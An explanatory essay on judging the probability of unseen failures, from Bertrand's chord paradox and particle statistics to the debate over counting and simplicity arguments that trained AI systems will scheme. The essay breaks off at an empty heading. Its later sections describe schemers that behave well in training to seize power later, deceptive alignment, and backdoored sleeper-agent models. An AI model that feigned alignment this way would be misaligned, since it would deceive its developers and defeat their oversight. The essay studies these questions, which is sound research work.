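# Estimating how likely a failure is when none has been counted

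## What it means to call a failure likely when none has been counted

Engineers, biologists and AI researchers often have to judge how likely a system is to fail in a way that no one has yet seen it fail. A reactor designer needs to estimate the probability of core damage before the reactor has run. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, argue over whether future systems will scheme, meaning perform well in training in order to gain power later for an unintended goal. With no failures to count, people reason instead from the number of ways things could go wrong, how simple each way is, or some symmetry among the possibilities. Such reasoning has had some great successes in physics, but it can also give several incompatible answers to the same question.

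A *failure mode* is one distinct way a system can go wrong. For example, a valve sticking open and a valve sticking shut are two failure modes. The *base rate* of a failure mode is how often it occurs in a stated class of systems or trials, such as two stuck valves per thousand valves per year. A *prior* is a probability that someone assigns before considering the evidence in question. A good base rate, where one exists, usually serves as the prior. Where nobody has recorded a failure, the prior has to come from somewhere else, because a hundred trials without a failure are consistent with a true rate of either zero or one in a thousand.

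The words "in a stated class" matter because the same object belongs to many classes. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, retell a case about a rodeo where only ten of the thousand people attending paid. Ten of the thousand were Boy Scouts, of whom nine paid, and three were Canadians, of whom two paid. Alfred, who attended, is both a Canadian and a Boy Scout. The frequency of sneaking in was 0.99 among all attendees, 0.1 among the Scouts, and 0.33 among the Canadians. All three frequencies are correct, but each gives a different probability that Alfred sneaked in. Looking only at Canadian Boy Scouts doesn't help, because Alfred is the only one. This is the *reference class problem*. It also arises for a new kind of machine, which belongs to several classes with different records and is the only member of the class that fits it best. Roth and Tolbert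 argue that the problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions at once, because two models that disagree about many people can be checked against what happens to those people, but they concede that it remains for a single case.

### Choosing what to count

The traditional rule for assigning probabilities without frequencies is the *principle of indifference*, which gives possibilities equal probability when nobody knows of anything that favours one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) traces the idea to Laplace, who in 1814 took the probability of an event to be the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all equally possible cases. John Maynard Keynes, who criticised the rule, later named it.

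If every possible case is given equal probability, the result depends on how the cases are divided. With two cases, that a device works or that it fails, the probability of failure is 1/2. If an engineer divides failure into overheating, short circuit and cracked casing, three of the four cases are failures and the probability rises to 3/4, although the device has not changed. Always using the finest division available does not solve the problem for continuous quantities, because they have no finest division. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known example of this difficulty in 1889.

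An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle of radius R, with its corners on the circle. If a chord (a straight line joining two points of the circle) is chosen at random, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

One way to answer is to choose the chord's two endpoints at random on the circumference. If we turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first endpoint, the chord is longer than a side only if the second endpoint falls on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circumference, so the probability is 1/3. Another way is to choose a radius, pick a point at random along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies less than R/2 from the centre, which covers half the radius, so the probability is 1/2. A third way is to pick a point at random inside the circle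 and draw the chord whose midpoint is that point. The point must again lie within R/2 of the centre, but this region is a disc with a quarter of the circle's area, so the probability is 1/4.

All of these methods spread probability evenly, over endpoints, distances and areas respectively, but their answers differ substantially. Long and short chords are equally common if distances are uniform, but short chords are three times as common as long ones if areas are uniform. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that any answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with the principle of indifference, which on the paper's reading requires only that rotating the circle should make no difference.

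Bertrand's question may just be badly worded, since each answer is right for some way of drawing chords. An example from physics is harder to dismiss, because there the physical world determines how the outcomes are drawn. Suppose two particles of the same kind are put into two boxes. In the classical count, each particle can go left or right, which makes four equally likely cases, two of which have one particle in each box. In the 1920s, Satyendra Nath Bose and Albert Einstein used a count in which swapping the particles does not make a new case, so there are three equally likely arrangements. In a third count, named after Enrico Fermi and Paul Dirac, two particles can never share a box. *Identity and Individuality in Quantum Theory* (2000), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes all three counts, which give the following probabilities.

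| Arrangement | Classical | Bose–Einstein | Fermi–Dirac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the left box | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| One in each box | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Both in the right box | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |

The arithmetic in each column is correct, and each column gives its own cases equal weight. But photons, the particles of light, follow the Bose–Einstein column and electrons follow the Fermi–Dirac column, while the classical column fits no known particles. Physicists needed observations to decide which count was right. Bose's way of counting is used to derive Planck's law, the formula for the radiation of a hot body (*Satyendra Nath Bose*, 2022). On one reading that the encyclopedia describes, the particles are ordinary individuals, and the classical count is wrong because it includes joint states that they can never occupy. An outsider counting failure modes can make the same mistake by including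 possibilities that the system cannot reach.

### Known symmetry and mere ignorance

In *The Well-Posed Problem*, the physicist Jaynes (1973) thought that physicists and philosophers had given up on Bertrand's question too early. Maxwell had predicted the viscosity of gases by deciding which molecular states were equally possible, without any frequency data, and experiments confirmed his prediction. Jaynes argued that this success meant the principle of indifference deserved a better method of application. He proposed applying it to whole problems rather than to events, so two people who face the same problem with the same information should assign the same probabilities.

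Jaynes pictured someone tossing long straws at a circle on the floor. Bertrand's question doesn't specify which way the observer faces, how big the circle is or exactly where it lies, so if it has a definite answer, that answer cannot depend on any of these. Because the observer's direction is unspecified, the probability density of the chord's midpoint, per unit of area, depends only on its distance r from the centre. Call this density f(r). The question is the same for a small circle inside a large one, apart from scale, and this forces f(r) = q·r^(q−2) / (2πR^q) for some positive q, where R is the circle's radius. The probability of a long chord is then (1/2)^q. Uniform endpoints, which give 1/3, do not fit this formula, while q = 1 gives 1/2 and q = 2 gives 1/4. Finally, a single straw can cross two circles that lie slightly apart, and the same law has to hold for both. Only q = 1 meets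 that condition, so the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely matched the predicted spread.

Jaynes did not claim to deduce this frequency from ignorance alone. Having no reason to prefer one event over another, he wrote, "is not enough to make them occur equally often", and a precise enough machine could toss straws to produce any distribution. To apply his calculation to the experiment, he relied on a factual premise about human aim. Someone who cannot reliably hit the circle certainly cannot produce one pattern of chords on this circle and a different pattern on a circle an inch away.

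Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, replied that Jaynes's answer depended on the choice to throw straws. Suppose we instead throw darts, each with a straw threaded on it, and turn the straw until the dart marks the midpoint of the chord. If the circle is then shifted slightly, the midpoint stays where it is and the chord changes, whereas in Jaynes's set-up the line stays and its midpoint changes. Requiring that position not matter therefore gives a different equation, with the solution q = 2, and the answer is 1/4. With a spinner that picks first a point on the circumference and then a direction, the same symmetries of rotation, size and position give 1/3.

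Drory also ran an experiment in which he stood a pointed stick on the edge of a circle and let it fall, 700 times. It fell across the circle 363 times, and in 123 of those the chord was longer than the triangle's side, a proportion of 0.339. If Jaynes's answer of 1/2 had applied to this procedure, the number would have been about 181. A hand-held stick is imprecise, and Drory worried about slight tilts, but they are unlikely to explain so large a difference. Both experiments came out as predicted because each calculation described the procedure the experimenter then used.

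Shackel says in *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference* that there are only two ways to try to resolve the paradox, either by splitting the question into several distinct ones or by showing that it was well posed all along. Jaynes tried the second. Drory's results are strong evidence against that approach, because the symmetries determine an answer only once someone has specified how the chords are chosen. Jaynes's method is still useful, but only for working out the probabilities for a procedure that one already knows.

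The important thing, then, is the *generating process*, meaning whatever produces the outcomes, such as training, manufacture, programming or mutation. After a thorough shuffle of a deck of cards, every card is equally likely to be on top for a physical reason, which is that the shuffler lacks the control to preserve the original order. Someone who has never opened a sealed deck from the factory also has no reason to expect one card on top rather than another, and may sensibly offer odds of 51 to 1 against the ace of spades. But if the factory packs every deck in the same order, a thousand decks will all have the same top card. This person and someone betting on the shuffled deck both give each card a probability of 1 in 52, but only the person betting on the shuffled deck can use that probability to predict how often a card will be on top.

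### Counting, simplicity and symmetry

Arguments about unseen failures mostly take one of three forms. A *counting argument* is that a property is likely because more of the possibilities have it. For example, someone might argue that a new sorting program will probably fail because there are far more ways to write one that fails than one that works. A *simplicity argument* is that something is more likely because it has a shorter description. A *symmetry argument* is that outcomes are equally likely because swapping them changes nothing relevant, as when an engineer expects the left and right engines of an aircraft to fail equally often.

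A short calculation connects counting with simplicity. There are 2^n programs that are n bits long, where a bit is a single 0 or 1. If a behaviour needs k particular bits to have particular values and the remaining n−k bits make no difference, then 2^(n−k) programs produce it, a share of 2^(−k) of the total. With n = 20, 32,768 programs produce a behaviour that needs 5 fixed bits, and 1,024 produce one that needs 10. The simpler behaviour has 32 times as many programs because its *description length*, the number of bits needed to specify it in the given language, is five bits shorter, and each bit fewer doubles the count.

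*Randomness* applies the same idea to explaining where a pattern came from. Suppose someone finds a regular string of n bits. Coin tosses produce that exact string with a probability of about 2^(−n). If a k-bit program can produce the string, a computer running a program chosen by coin tosses produces it with a probability of at least 2^(−k). The computer is therefore about 2^(n−k) times as likely to be the source. For a 1,000-bit string and a 100-bit program, that factor is 2^900.

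The argument assumes that programs are generated by coin tosses, which is not how a programmer writes a sorting program. It also depends on the choice of language, because a behaviour that takes few bits to specify in one language may take many in another. And a short description does not guarantee a high probability. In the practical systems that *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) considers, an output's complexity sets an upper limit on its probability, but the actual probability can be far lower. Complex outputs are therefore reliably rare, but some simple outputs are rare too. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) examined this gap in short RNA molecules and a very small neural network, defining an output's probability as the share of all inputs that lead to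 it. Outputs fell further below the limit when the inputs that produced them were less random, so information about the inputs improved the predictions.

For AI, the generating process is training. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. A modern language model has billions of them. The training software feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats this with other examples, perhaps millions of times. In reinforcement learning, a score for what the network did replaces the desired output. Very many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well but behave differently on new inputs. If every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, a network that detects grass scores as well as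 one that detects cows. A training method's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others is called its *inductive bias*. Training reaches a solution step by step from a starting point. If it instead picked at random among the settings that fit the data, the probability of getting a grass detector would be the share of those settings that detect grass. Experiments are needed to find out how closely the results of actual training match that share.

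### Four strengths of claim

"This failure is likely" can mean several things, and people shift between them. The weakest claim is that the failure is possible. A stronger claim is that it is likelier than some other failure, and a still stronger one gives a ratio, for instance that it is 32 times as likely. The strongest gives an absolute rate, such as one system in a thousand. The absolute rates of two failures determine their ratio, and the ratio determines which is likelier, but the reverse does not hold. For example, if programs are chosen at random, a behaviour that needs 105 fixed bits is 32 times as likely as one that needs 110, yet a computer that tried a billion random programs a second would not be expected to find either within the present age of the universe.

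An argument can also be right about a weaker claim, such as which outcomes are possible, and wrong about a stronger one, such as which outcomes are more likely. For photons, the classical count of two particles in two boxes gets the possibilities right, since all the arrangements can occur, but it makes one photon in each box twice as likely as both on the left, when the two are equally likely. For electrons, it is wrong even about which arrangements are possible.

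These claims also require different evidence. A single clear case shows that a failure is possible. Showing that one failure is more likely than another, or by how much, requires counting both under comparable conditions. An absolute rate needs a reference class and a unit, such as per trained model, per flight or per thousand lines of code, and a failure can sound rare in one unit and common in another. If an AI model gives one bad answer per million requests, most users would never see one, but a company that handles ten million requests a day would produce about ten every day.

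## The counting argument that AI systems will scheme

A scheming model would behave well on its developers' tests, so good test results are weak evidence about how common schemers are. Some researchers have instead tried to judge the danger from the number of goals that would lead a model to scheme. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) sets out this argument in detail, along with several reasons to distrust it.

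### The strict and hazy arguments

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an *episode*, roughly the period over which training pushes the model to do well. Carlsmith lists four kinds of model that would score highly. The first wants gold coins in the episode, which is what the training rewards. The second wants something that almost always comes with gold coins, and the third wants the reward itself. The fourth is a schemer, which wants something beyond the episode and collects coins because good performance now will help it gain power later.

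The strict counting argument then runs as follows:

1. A non-scheming model needs a fairly specific goal to score highly, such as gold coins in this episode.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, as long as scheming is a good way to pursue it.
3. More possible schemers than possible non-schemers would therefore score highly.
4. Other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

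The condition in premise 2 is hard to meet. In the usual story, a model performs well so that training won't change its goal. Carlsmith doubts this would work reliably, because training may keep changing the goal anyway. The model also needs a good enough chance of gaining power later to make up for whatever it gives up now. If scheming is a poor strategy, most long-term goals will not produce good training performance, and schemers may not outnumber non-schemers.

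Carlsmith does not endorse the step from premise 3 to the conclusion. The natural way to justify it is to assume that training is equally likely to pick any high-scoring model. But schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that might affect which of them training picks. Suppose Bob eats out in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If he prefers Mexican food, the ratio hardly matters. Someone who doesn't know his taste might reasonably divide probability among cuisines rather than restaurants, although the number of restaurants still matters somewhat, since a larger group probably includes some better ones.

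The count also leaves out how strongly training selects. Factories build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not a car. Suppose there were 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming one, a figure Carlsmith made up. If each training step can halve the set of goals still in play, and the halvings remove schemers in particular, 100 such steps would cancel that ratio. A very large training run may take more than a million. But two models that give the same answers in training get the same reward, so something else has to separate them. Carlsmith thinks extra reasoning may do so, because a schemer has to keep working out when to behave and when to defect, which could reduce its performance somewhat.

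Carlsmith himself relies on a looser argument, which he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score highly, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training would avoid them all. The number of goals that lead to scheming is a reason to take it seriously, but does not determine its probability. A model could also perform well because it wants its developers to get pay rises, but Carlsmith would not give that possibility significant weight, because so few goals lead to it. He describes the hazy argument as "unprincipled and informal", and he wonders whether scheming seems plausible to him partly because people around him discuss it so much.

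He puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than human level, pursues goals coherently and understands that it is in training. He assumes that developers have trained the model by standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks.

### A parallel argument about overfitting

The AI researchers Belrose and Pope (2024) parodied the counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A network *overfits* when it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. A network that does well on new examples must compute a fairly specific function (a rule that assigns an output to every input), while a network that overfits can do almost anything on inputs it has not seen. There are therefore more ways to overfit than to generalise, so by the counting argument's reasoning, training should produce networks that overfit.

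They work this out for a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add numbers of up to four digits. Each number has 10,000 possible values, which makes 100,000,000 pairs, and the sums run from 0 to 19,998. A function assigns one of these 19,999 sums to every pair, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions, or about 10^430,100,828. The training set had 992 problems, and about 10^430,096,561 of the functions answer all of them correctly.

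If all of these functions were equally likely, the network would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each new problem right, or about 5,000 correct answers out of nearly 100 million. The share of functions that get more than half of the new problems right was too small for Belrose and Pope's software to compute, but a rough upper bound is 1 in 10^184,000,000. Real networks do generalise on this task. The counting argument also implies that larger networks should do worse, because they can compute more functions and most of those generalise badly. But wider networks generalise at least as well as narrow ones if the training settings suit their width.

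Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples, as shown by an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues that Belrose and Pope cite. They trained networks to sort examples into two classes, but added a term to the training objective that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks got almost every training example right but scored below 53% on further new examples, where guessing would score 50%. A network trained in the ordinary way also fitted the training examples almost perfectly, but scored 98.5% on new ones. The bad networks' weights were usually close to those of the good one. Bad solutions therefore exist near the ones that ordinary training finds, but ordinary training does not normally end at them.

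This is very strong evidence that training is nothing like a random draw from the functions that fit the data, so any version of the strict argument that relies on such a draw fails. But the evidence does not show that schemers are rare, because a schemer would pass the same test. The new addition problems came from the same source as the training problems, and a schemer correctly answers any problem it thinks is part of its training or testing.

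### What to expect before seeing the evidence

Carlsmith replied in the comments on Belrose and Pope's post. He accepted that his hazy argument would have given substantial weight to overfitting, and thought this would have been sensible before anyone had evidence about neural networks. Suppose a city has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, so we think Bob probably ate Chinese food. The city also has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and we then learn that Bob went golfing last week. Similar reasoning would have led us to guess wrongly that he went to the cinema, but Carlsmith sees little reason to change the guess about the restaurant.

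Belrose and Pope's criticism seems to be stronger against the strict version than the hazy one, though they hold that it applies equally to both. Someone who gave overfitting a probability of 90% would have been surprised by a result they had given one chance in ten. Someone who treated all the functions as equally likely would have seen a result with less than one chance in 10^184,000,000, and should have dropped the assumption after a single trained network. The parody doesn't refute the hazy argument because so little follows from that argument. For the same reason, the hazy argument gives no grounds for choosing 25% over 5%.

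Carlsmith also considered whether the success of neural networks might count against scheming more directly, as evidence of what training tends to find. If Bob had sought out Mexican restaurants in another city, that would change our estimate. To argue this way about AI, someone has to name a property that training favours and show that schemers lack it. Schemers don't lack similar behaviour in training and testing, since they pursue the same goal in both. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but some researchers think schemers are the simpler models.

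He then asked what should replace the principle of indifference. If one of the thousand people in a town is a murderer, the probability that it is Mortimer Snodgrass seems to be about one in a thousand, even though the murderer wasn't chosen by anything like a dice roll. One of the post's authors answered that a detective who used information about who commits murders would do better than one who treated everyone as equally likely to be guilty. Counting people is a reasonable start in this case because the detective cares about convicting the right person. Goals have no such natural unit, since wanting paperclips is one goal or a million depending on whether each size of paperclip counts separately.

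### Counting functions or counting programs

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whose earlier work Carlsmith cites as an example of the counting argument, objected in a comment on the post that the parody counts functions when it should count programs. Many different programs can compute the same function.

Suppose some data points lie on a straight line. A program for the line takes n bits. A program that memorises the points takes 2n bits, plus m bits that set what it does on new inputs. Those m bits can take any values, so a memorising program has 2n fixed bits, while a program for the line has n. Each fixed bit halves the number of possible programs, so programs for the line are 2^n times as common as programs that memorise the points. Counting programs therefore predicts that networks will generalise.

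Hubinger then applied the count to scheming. He assumed that every capable model needs the same number of bits for its world knowledge and its method of searching for plans, so only the goal differs. The simplest aligned goal takes *a* bits. A schemer needs *l* bits to specify that it has a long-term goal and *b* more to specify which one. Any setting of those *b* bits gives a schemer, so schemers have a total weight of 2^(−*l*), while the aligned goal has a weight of 2^(−*a*). Schemers are more likely whenever *l* is less than *a*, even if every scheming goal is more complex than the aligned one.

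For example, if a is 30, l is 20 and b is 25, each scheming goal takes 45 bits and has 1/32,768 of the aligned goal's weight. But there are 2^25 scheming goals, about 34 million, so together they outweigh the aligned goal by 1,024 to 1.

These lengths are invented, as nobody has measured l or a in a real network. Hubinger acknowledged that the division into knowledge, search and goal was not very realistic. One of the post's authors replied that neural networks do not resemble programs made of random bits, and that giving short programs more weight is a substantive assumption, not indifference. Hubinger answered that the extra weight follows from giving each bit an equal chance of being 0 or 1. Both are right about the mathematics, because treating bits equally means treating programs unequally. Only the facts about training can settle whether to treat bits or programs equally.

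Critics also doubted that the earlier arguments had been about programs. In a talk, Hubinger had said that there was essentially only one model of a fully aligned kind, although many programs could produce the same behaviour. He replied that the talk had simplified the argument, and that he would be happy to count settings of a network's weights instead, but nobody understands those well enough to do it effectively. One of his critics agreed. The post's author said that the right calculation would start from the actual distribution of the initial weights, which would leave no role for indifference. By this stage the two sides agreed that counting functions gives the wrong answer, but neither had a count of weight settings to replace it.

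They still drew opposite lessons from the success of neural networks. Belrose and Pope took it as a reason to dismiss counting arguments. Hubinger said he expects deceptive models entirely because neural networks don't overfit. If training tends to find simple strategies that explain a lot of data, pretending to be aligned might be one of those strategies. If networks tended to memorise, he would worry less, though the networks would also be less capable.

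Hubinger also pointed to the Sleeper Agents experiment, in which he and others trained deceptive behaviour into language models and then tried to remove it. Further training removed it from small models but not from large ones. He first said this disproved the idea that training naturally removes deceptive reasoning, then conceded that "disprove" was perhaps too strong. A critic had objected that the experimenters put the behaviour there themselves. The experiment is good evidence that such behaviour can persist, but it does not show how often training would produce it.

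### Whether counting adds anything to weighting

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, later commented on the post that counting and simplicity are the same argument. A list of possible goals starting with aardvarks and abacuses is much longer than a list containing only helpfulness. Similarly, "the goal is", followed by whatever happens to be in the computer's memory, is a shorter, and so simpler, specification than "the goal is helpfulness". Both descriptions favour an arbitrary goal, because a shorter specification leaves more bits free to vary.

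Zack Davis, who had reviewed the post, asked what counting adds if simplicity determines the weights. Most lottery tickets lose, so a given ticket will probably lose, but this inference holds only because every ticket has the same chance. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible value of its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the true value is close to 0.6. Another commenter replied that one multiplies the number of possibilities by their relative probability.

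That reply is correct, but it supports Davis. In the example with 34 million scheming goals, each goal took 45 bits, and together they outweighed the aligned goal by 1,024 to 1. If each took 60 bits, the same 34 million goals would have a total weight of 2^(−35), and the aligned goal would outweigh them by 32 to 1. The number of goals helps us calculate the total once we know the weights, but without them we can't infer even which side has more weight.

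Davis also gave a real case, in which researchers trained an agent on a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin to random places in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed the problem. Astronomically many strange goals would also have fitted those episodes, but the agent learned none of them, presumably because they were more complicated than collecting the coin.

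Byrnes thought this was weak evidence about scheming, because the agent in the game was far too limited to scheme. He argued that if a model understands its situation, every goal fits all the training data, because giving the right answers is the best way to serve any goal. He granted that counting arguments provide negligible evidence if, for other reasons, scheming of this kind is not a realistic possibility. He also accepted that deception takes more computation than honesty, which counts against it, though perhaps only very slightly. It is still disputed how far evidence from ordinary networks applies to models that could scheme. Davis said he needed to think more about it, and he lowered his score for the post from 9 to 1.

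In May 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong used Bertrand's chord to criticise counting arguments about AI. Its author argued that describing a complicated mind by its goals may distort proportions as badly as a Mercator map, which makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa. One commenter replied that the problem remains, because friendly goals are rare under almost any reasonable way of assigning the probabilities. The commenter's example was a vast network of the type used for language models, with random weights. Some settings of the weights would make it superintelligent, but only a vanishingly small fraction of those would also make it friendly. Making friendliness likely would require building a lot of very specific information into the probability distribution.

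The author answered with an example from biology. Of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet a selection process can evidently produce legs without difficulty.

The commenter is probably right that a random network is extremely unlikely to be friendly, but the same is true of almost any specific ability, such as adding four-digit numbers or speaking French. Training supplies the specific information that makes these abilities common. The commenter largely accepted this, and said that almost all the work is in finding out how training changes the odds. Purely as an illustration, the commenter gave a random superintelligent network a one in 10^9999 chance of being friendly, and a trained one a chance of about a half. The author accepted that counting arguments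 give some evidence, but less of it the further the count is from how developers actually train systems. The remaining question is whether the information from training favours friendly models over schemers when both give the same answers to the training problems.

### Whether goals are basic enough to count

The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed a restriction on the principle of indifference that would avoid some of its contradictions. As Belrose and Pope quote him, if X explains Y, then the initial probabilities for Y must come from those for X, or from something more basic. For example, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. If all lengths are equally likely, half the cubes have sides shorter than 50 centimetres, but if all volumes are equally likely, only an eighth do. When the factory's machine sets the length, length explains volume, so Huemer's rule gives one half.

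Belrose and Pope do not accept this rule, but they think many people who worry about scheming rely on something like it. If an AI had a separate "goal slot" whose contents explained everything the AI did, it would be legitimate to spread probability evenly over goals but not over behaviours. Someone could then accept the counting argument for scheming and reject the one for overfitting, which counts behaviours.

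They reject the view that goals are basic in this way, which they call *goal realism*. On their view, *goal reductionism*, a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and people then describe a pattern in those habits as a goal. Behaviour would then explain goals, so counting goals would break Huemer's rule. They add that a general-purpose goal slot would be inefficient, because the network would have to keep information that might serve any possible goal instead of specialising in the tasks it meets.

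Belrose and Pope also argue that even an explicit goal inside a system may be a poor guide to what the system does. Their example is a hospital planner in which a language model proposes many plans for operations, and a second network picks the plan it scores as least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Adding more proposals would turn up odd plans that happen to get extreme scores, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never performing surgery, rather than plans to hack the server or blackmail the hospital. The example makes it plausible that strong selection for an inner score need not produce scheming. But the second network only chooses among the language model's proposals, and a system that worked out its own plans step by step might behave differently. Belrose and Pope concede that real systems would be more complicated, though they expect the basic dynamics to be similar.

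Carlsmith replied that explicit goals do seem to explain human behaviour. A person books a flight to New York because they want to go there and know the flight will get them there. If an AI reasons like this, its goal is more than a label for its habits. He agreed that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if AI systems had goals only in a loose sense.

Even if Carlsmith is right about this, Huemer's rule does not permit us to count goals. A trained network's goal also has an explanation, in its initial weights, its training data and the changes that training made, so under the rule we have to start from those instead. Developers choose the distribution of the initial weights, so nobody has to guess it by indifference. Working out what training does to those weights is hard, and we can't do it with a principle for assigning probabilities in ignorance.

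### How people reached their probabilities

Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI systems at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Carlsmith's 25% is 250 times higher, but it applies only to systems that meet certain conditions. Both figures could be correct if only one future system in 250 met those conditions and no other system ever schemed. This difference in scope doesn't fully explain the gap, because Belrose and Pope also reject Carlsmith's reasons for worrying about the systems that do meet the conditions.

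Belrose and Pope arrived at their figure mainly by finding the arguments for scheming inadequate. But when an argument for a claim fails, we return to the probability we gave the claim before hearing it, and they don't say how they get a starting point as low as 0.1%. They briefly offer some evidence against scheming. They argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make it hard for them to carry out the chains of reasoning that a schemer needs. They also argue that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply on a subtle sign that it can escape. Both considerations could make scheming less likely, but we can't get a rate from either.

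Wheaton estimated the chance of scheming at under 1% in an entry for an essay contest held by Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that published Carlsmith's report. The estimate is based on the order in which a model learns things. Wheaton argues that the danger arises if a model acquires an unintended long-term goal before it understands what its developers want. Language models first learn to predict text, which teaches them much about following instructions and about ethics but gives them no reason to form long-term goals. When developers later train a model to follow instructions, it already understands what they want, so training only has to make that its goal.

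Wheaton also argues that small steps will not lead to scheming. A model needs both a long-term goal and the knowledge that it is in training in order to scheme, so moving slightly towards only one of these does not help it to scheme. Each step of training makes only changes that improve performance straight away, so it should not push towards either one for the sake of scheming.

This argument has the advantage of describing the generating process. But a model could acquire both properties for other reasons. Knowledge of its own situation is useful for real-world tasks, and Wheaton expects developers to train models deliberately for long-term goals, though only after shorter-term ones. The estimate of under 1% therefore depends on how reliably the safe order holds. Wheaton supports its reliability by judging one stage or another "very unlikely", and does not count how often it happens.

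Others have reached a much higher estimate for similar training. In *A Dialogue on Deceptive Alignment Risks* (2024), one speaker assigns probabilities to separate scenarios. In one, developers do more reinforcement learning on long tasks, and models learn simple stand-ins for the intended reward. The speaker thinks deception would be the best policy for most of these stand-in goals, and gives the scenario a probability of 20–25%.

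Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives no overall probability for *deceptive alignment*, its term for a system that knowingly pursues a long-term goal its developers do not want and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. It considers three factors instead. The first is the ability to plan towards many different goals, which it calls "very likely" to arise as models improve. The second is whether training rewards a misaligned goal of some sort, which it considers probable because flaws in what developers reward are very common and hard to avoid. The third and least certain is whether a model will generalise from its training to an undesirable long-term goal, which it rates as anything from very unlikely to plausible.

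Since all three factors are necessary, the probability of deceptive alignment cannot be higher than that of the least likely one. If there is a 2% chance that a model will form such a goal, deceptive alignment has at most a 2% chance, however certain the other factors are. When the DeepMind researchers wrote the document, they had examples of models learning unintended goals, but none in which the goal was long-term. They say the likelihood of a long-term goal depends on the model's inductive biases and on the setting in which people use it.

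## The argument that training favours simple goals

A schemer and a well-behaved model can earn the same score, so which one training produces depends on the training process's inductive bias. Hubinger thinks researchers understand two parts of that bias reasonably well, the preferences for simple programs and for fast ones. Before he answered the overfitting parody with a short calculation, he had made a longer argument in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger 2022). He compared three kinds of model that would all do perfectly in training and asked which takes the fewest bits to specify.

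### Three models with the same score

Hubinger assumes that training is varied enough to force the model to understand exactly what its developers want. An *internally aligned* model has the developers' objective written into it. A *corrigibly aligned* model instead has a pointer to that objective, so it wants whatever its developers want and works out what that is. A *deceptively aligned* model is a schemer. Hubinger illustrates the three with an analogy from the researcher Buck Shlegeris, in which God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he shares God's values, Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever the Bible tells him, and Blaise Pascal because he is afraid of hell.

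Hubinger then divides each model into a world model (what it knows), an optimisation procedure (how it finds plans) and an objective:

total description length = world model + optimisation procedure + objective

All three kinds of model need the same knowledge and planning ability, so Hubinger compares only their objectives. The internally aligned model's objective has to include everything the developers want. The corrigibly aligned model needs a pointer that picks out the right thing in every situation, which may also take a long description. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a very short pointer to its mother, but the pointer picks out the wrong target if a human raises the duckling. The schemer needs only the simplest possible long-term goal, perhaps gold coins or paperclips. As the developers' objective gets more complicated, the other two models need longer descriptions,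 while the schemer's stays the same length. Hubinger concludes that for a complicated enough objective, the schemer is the simplest of the three.

By the same reasoning, a simple training objective is less dangerous. Hubinger guesses that training a model only to predict text will not produce schemers, partly because prediction is simple to specify. Further training to win human approval could produce them.

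Hubinger thinks training favours the schemer but does not know by how much. He describes developers as "some number of bits underwater", and says that if the number is 10, a modest change to training might be enough to overcome the advantage, but if it is 10,000, they may have to redesign training altogether. If each extra bit halves a model's probability, 10 bits give odds of 1,024 to 1 in the schemer's favour, and 10,000 bits give odds of about 10^3010 to 1. In the comments, Hubinger estimated a 70% chance of eventually getting deceptive alignment if developers keep scaling up language models, and 90% if they keep scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments, though he asked readers not to take the numbers too seriously. Even a 10-bit advantage would imply a probability of 99.9%, so his lower estimates presumably reflect doubt about whether the count of bits describes training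 at all.

One such doubt is whether training produces much the same model whatever path it takes. The comparison holds only if this is roughly true, and Hubinger leans towards thinking it is. But he also cites an experiment in which copies of the language model BERT, after further training on identical data, sometimes generalised very differently. If the path matters, a model with a short description may still be hard to reach through training. Hubinger argues that schemers would be likely in this case too, because stretching a model's existing goals into long-term ones is a small change that immediately improves its performance. Robert Kirk, commenting on the talk, was less sure that the change is small. The model would first need to understand the long term well enough to plan for it, and some of the goals it picks up, such as starting to wrap up near the end of a task, may have no natural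 long-term version.

### How much a schemer saves

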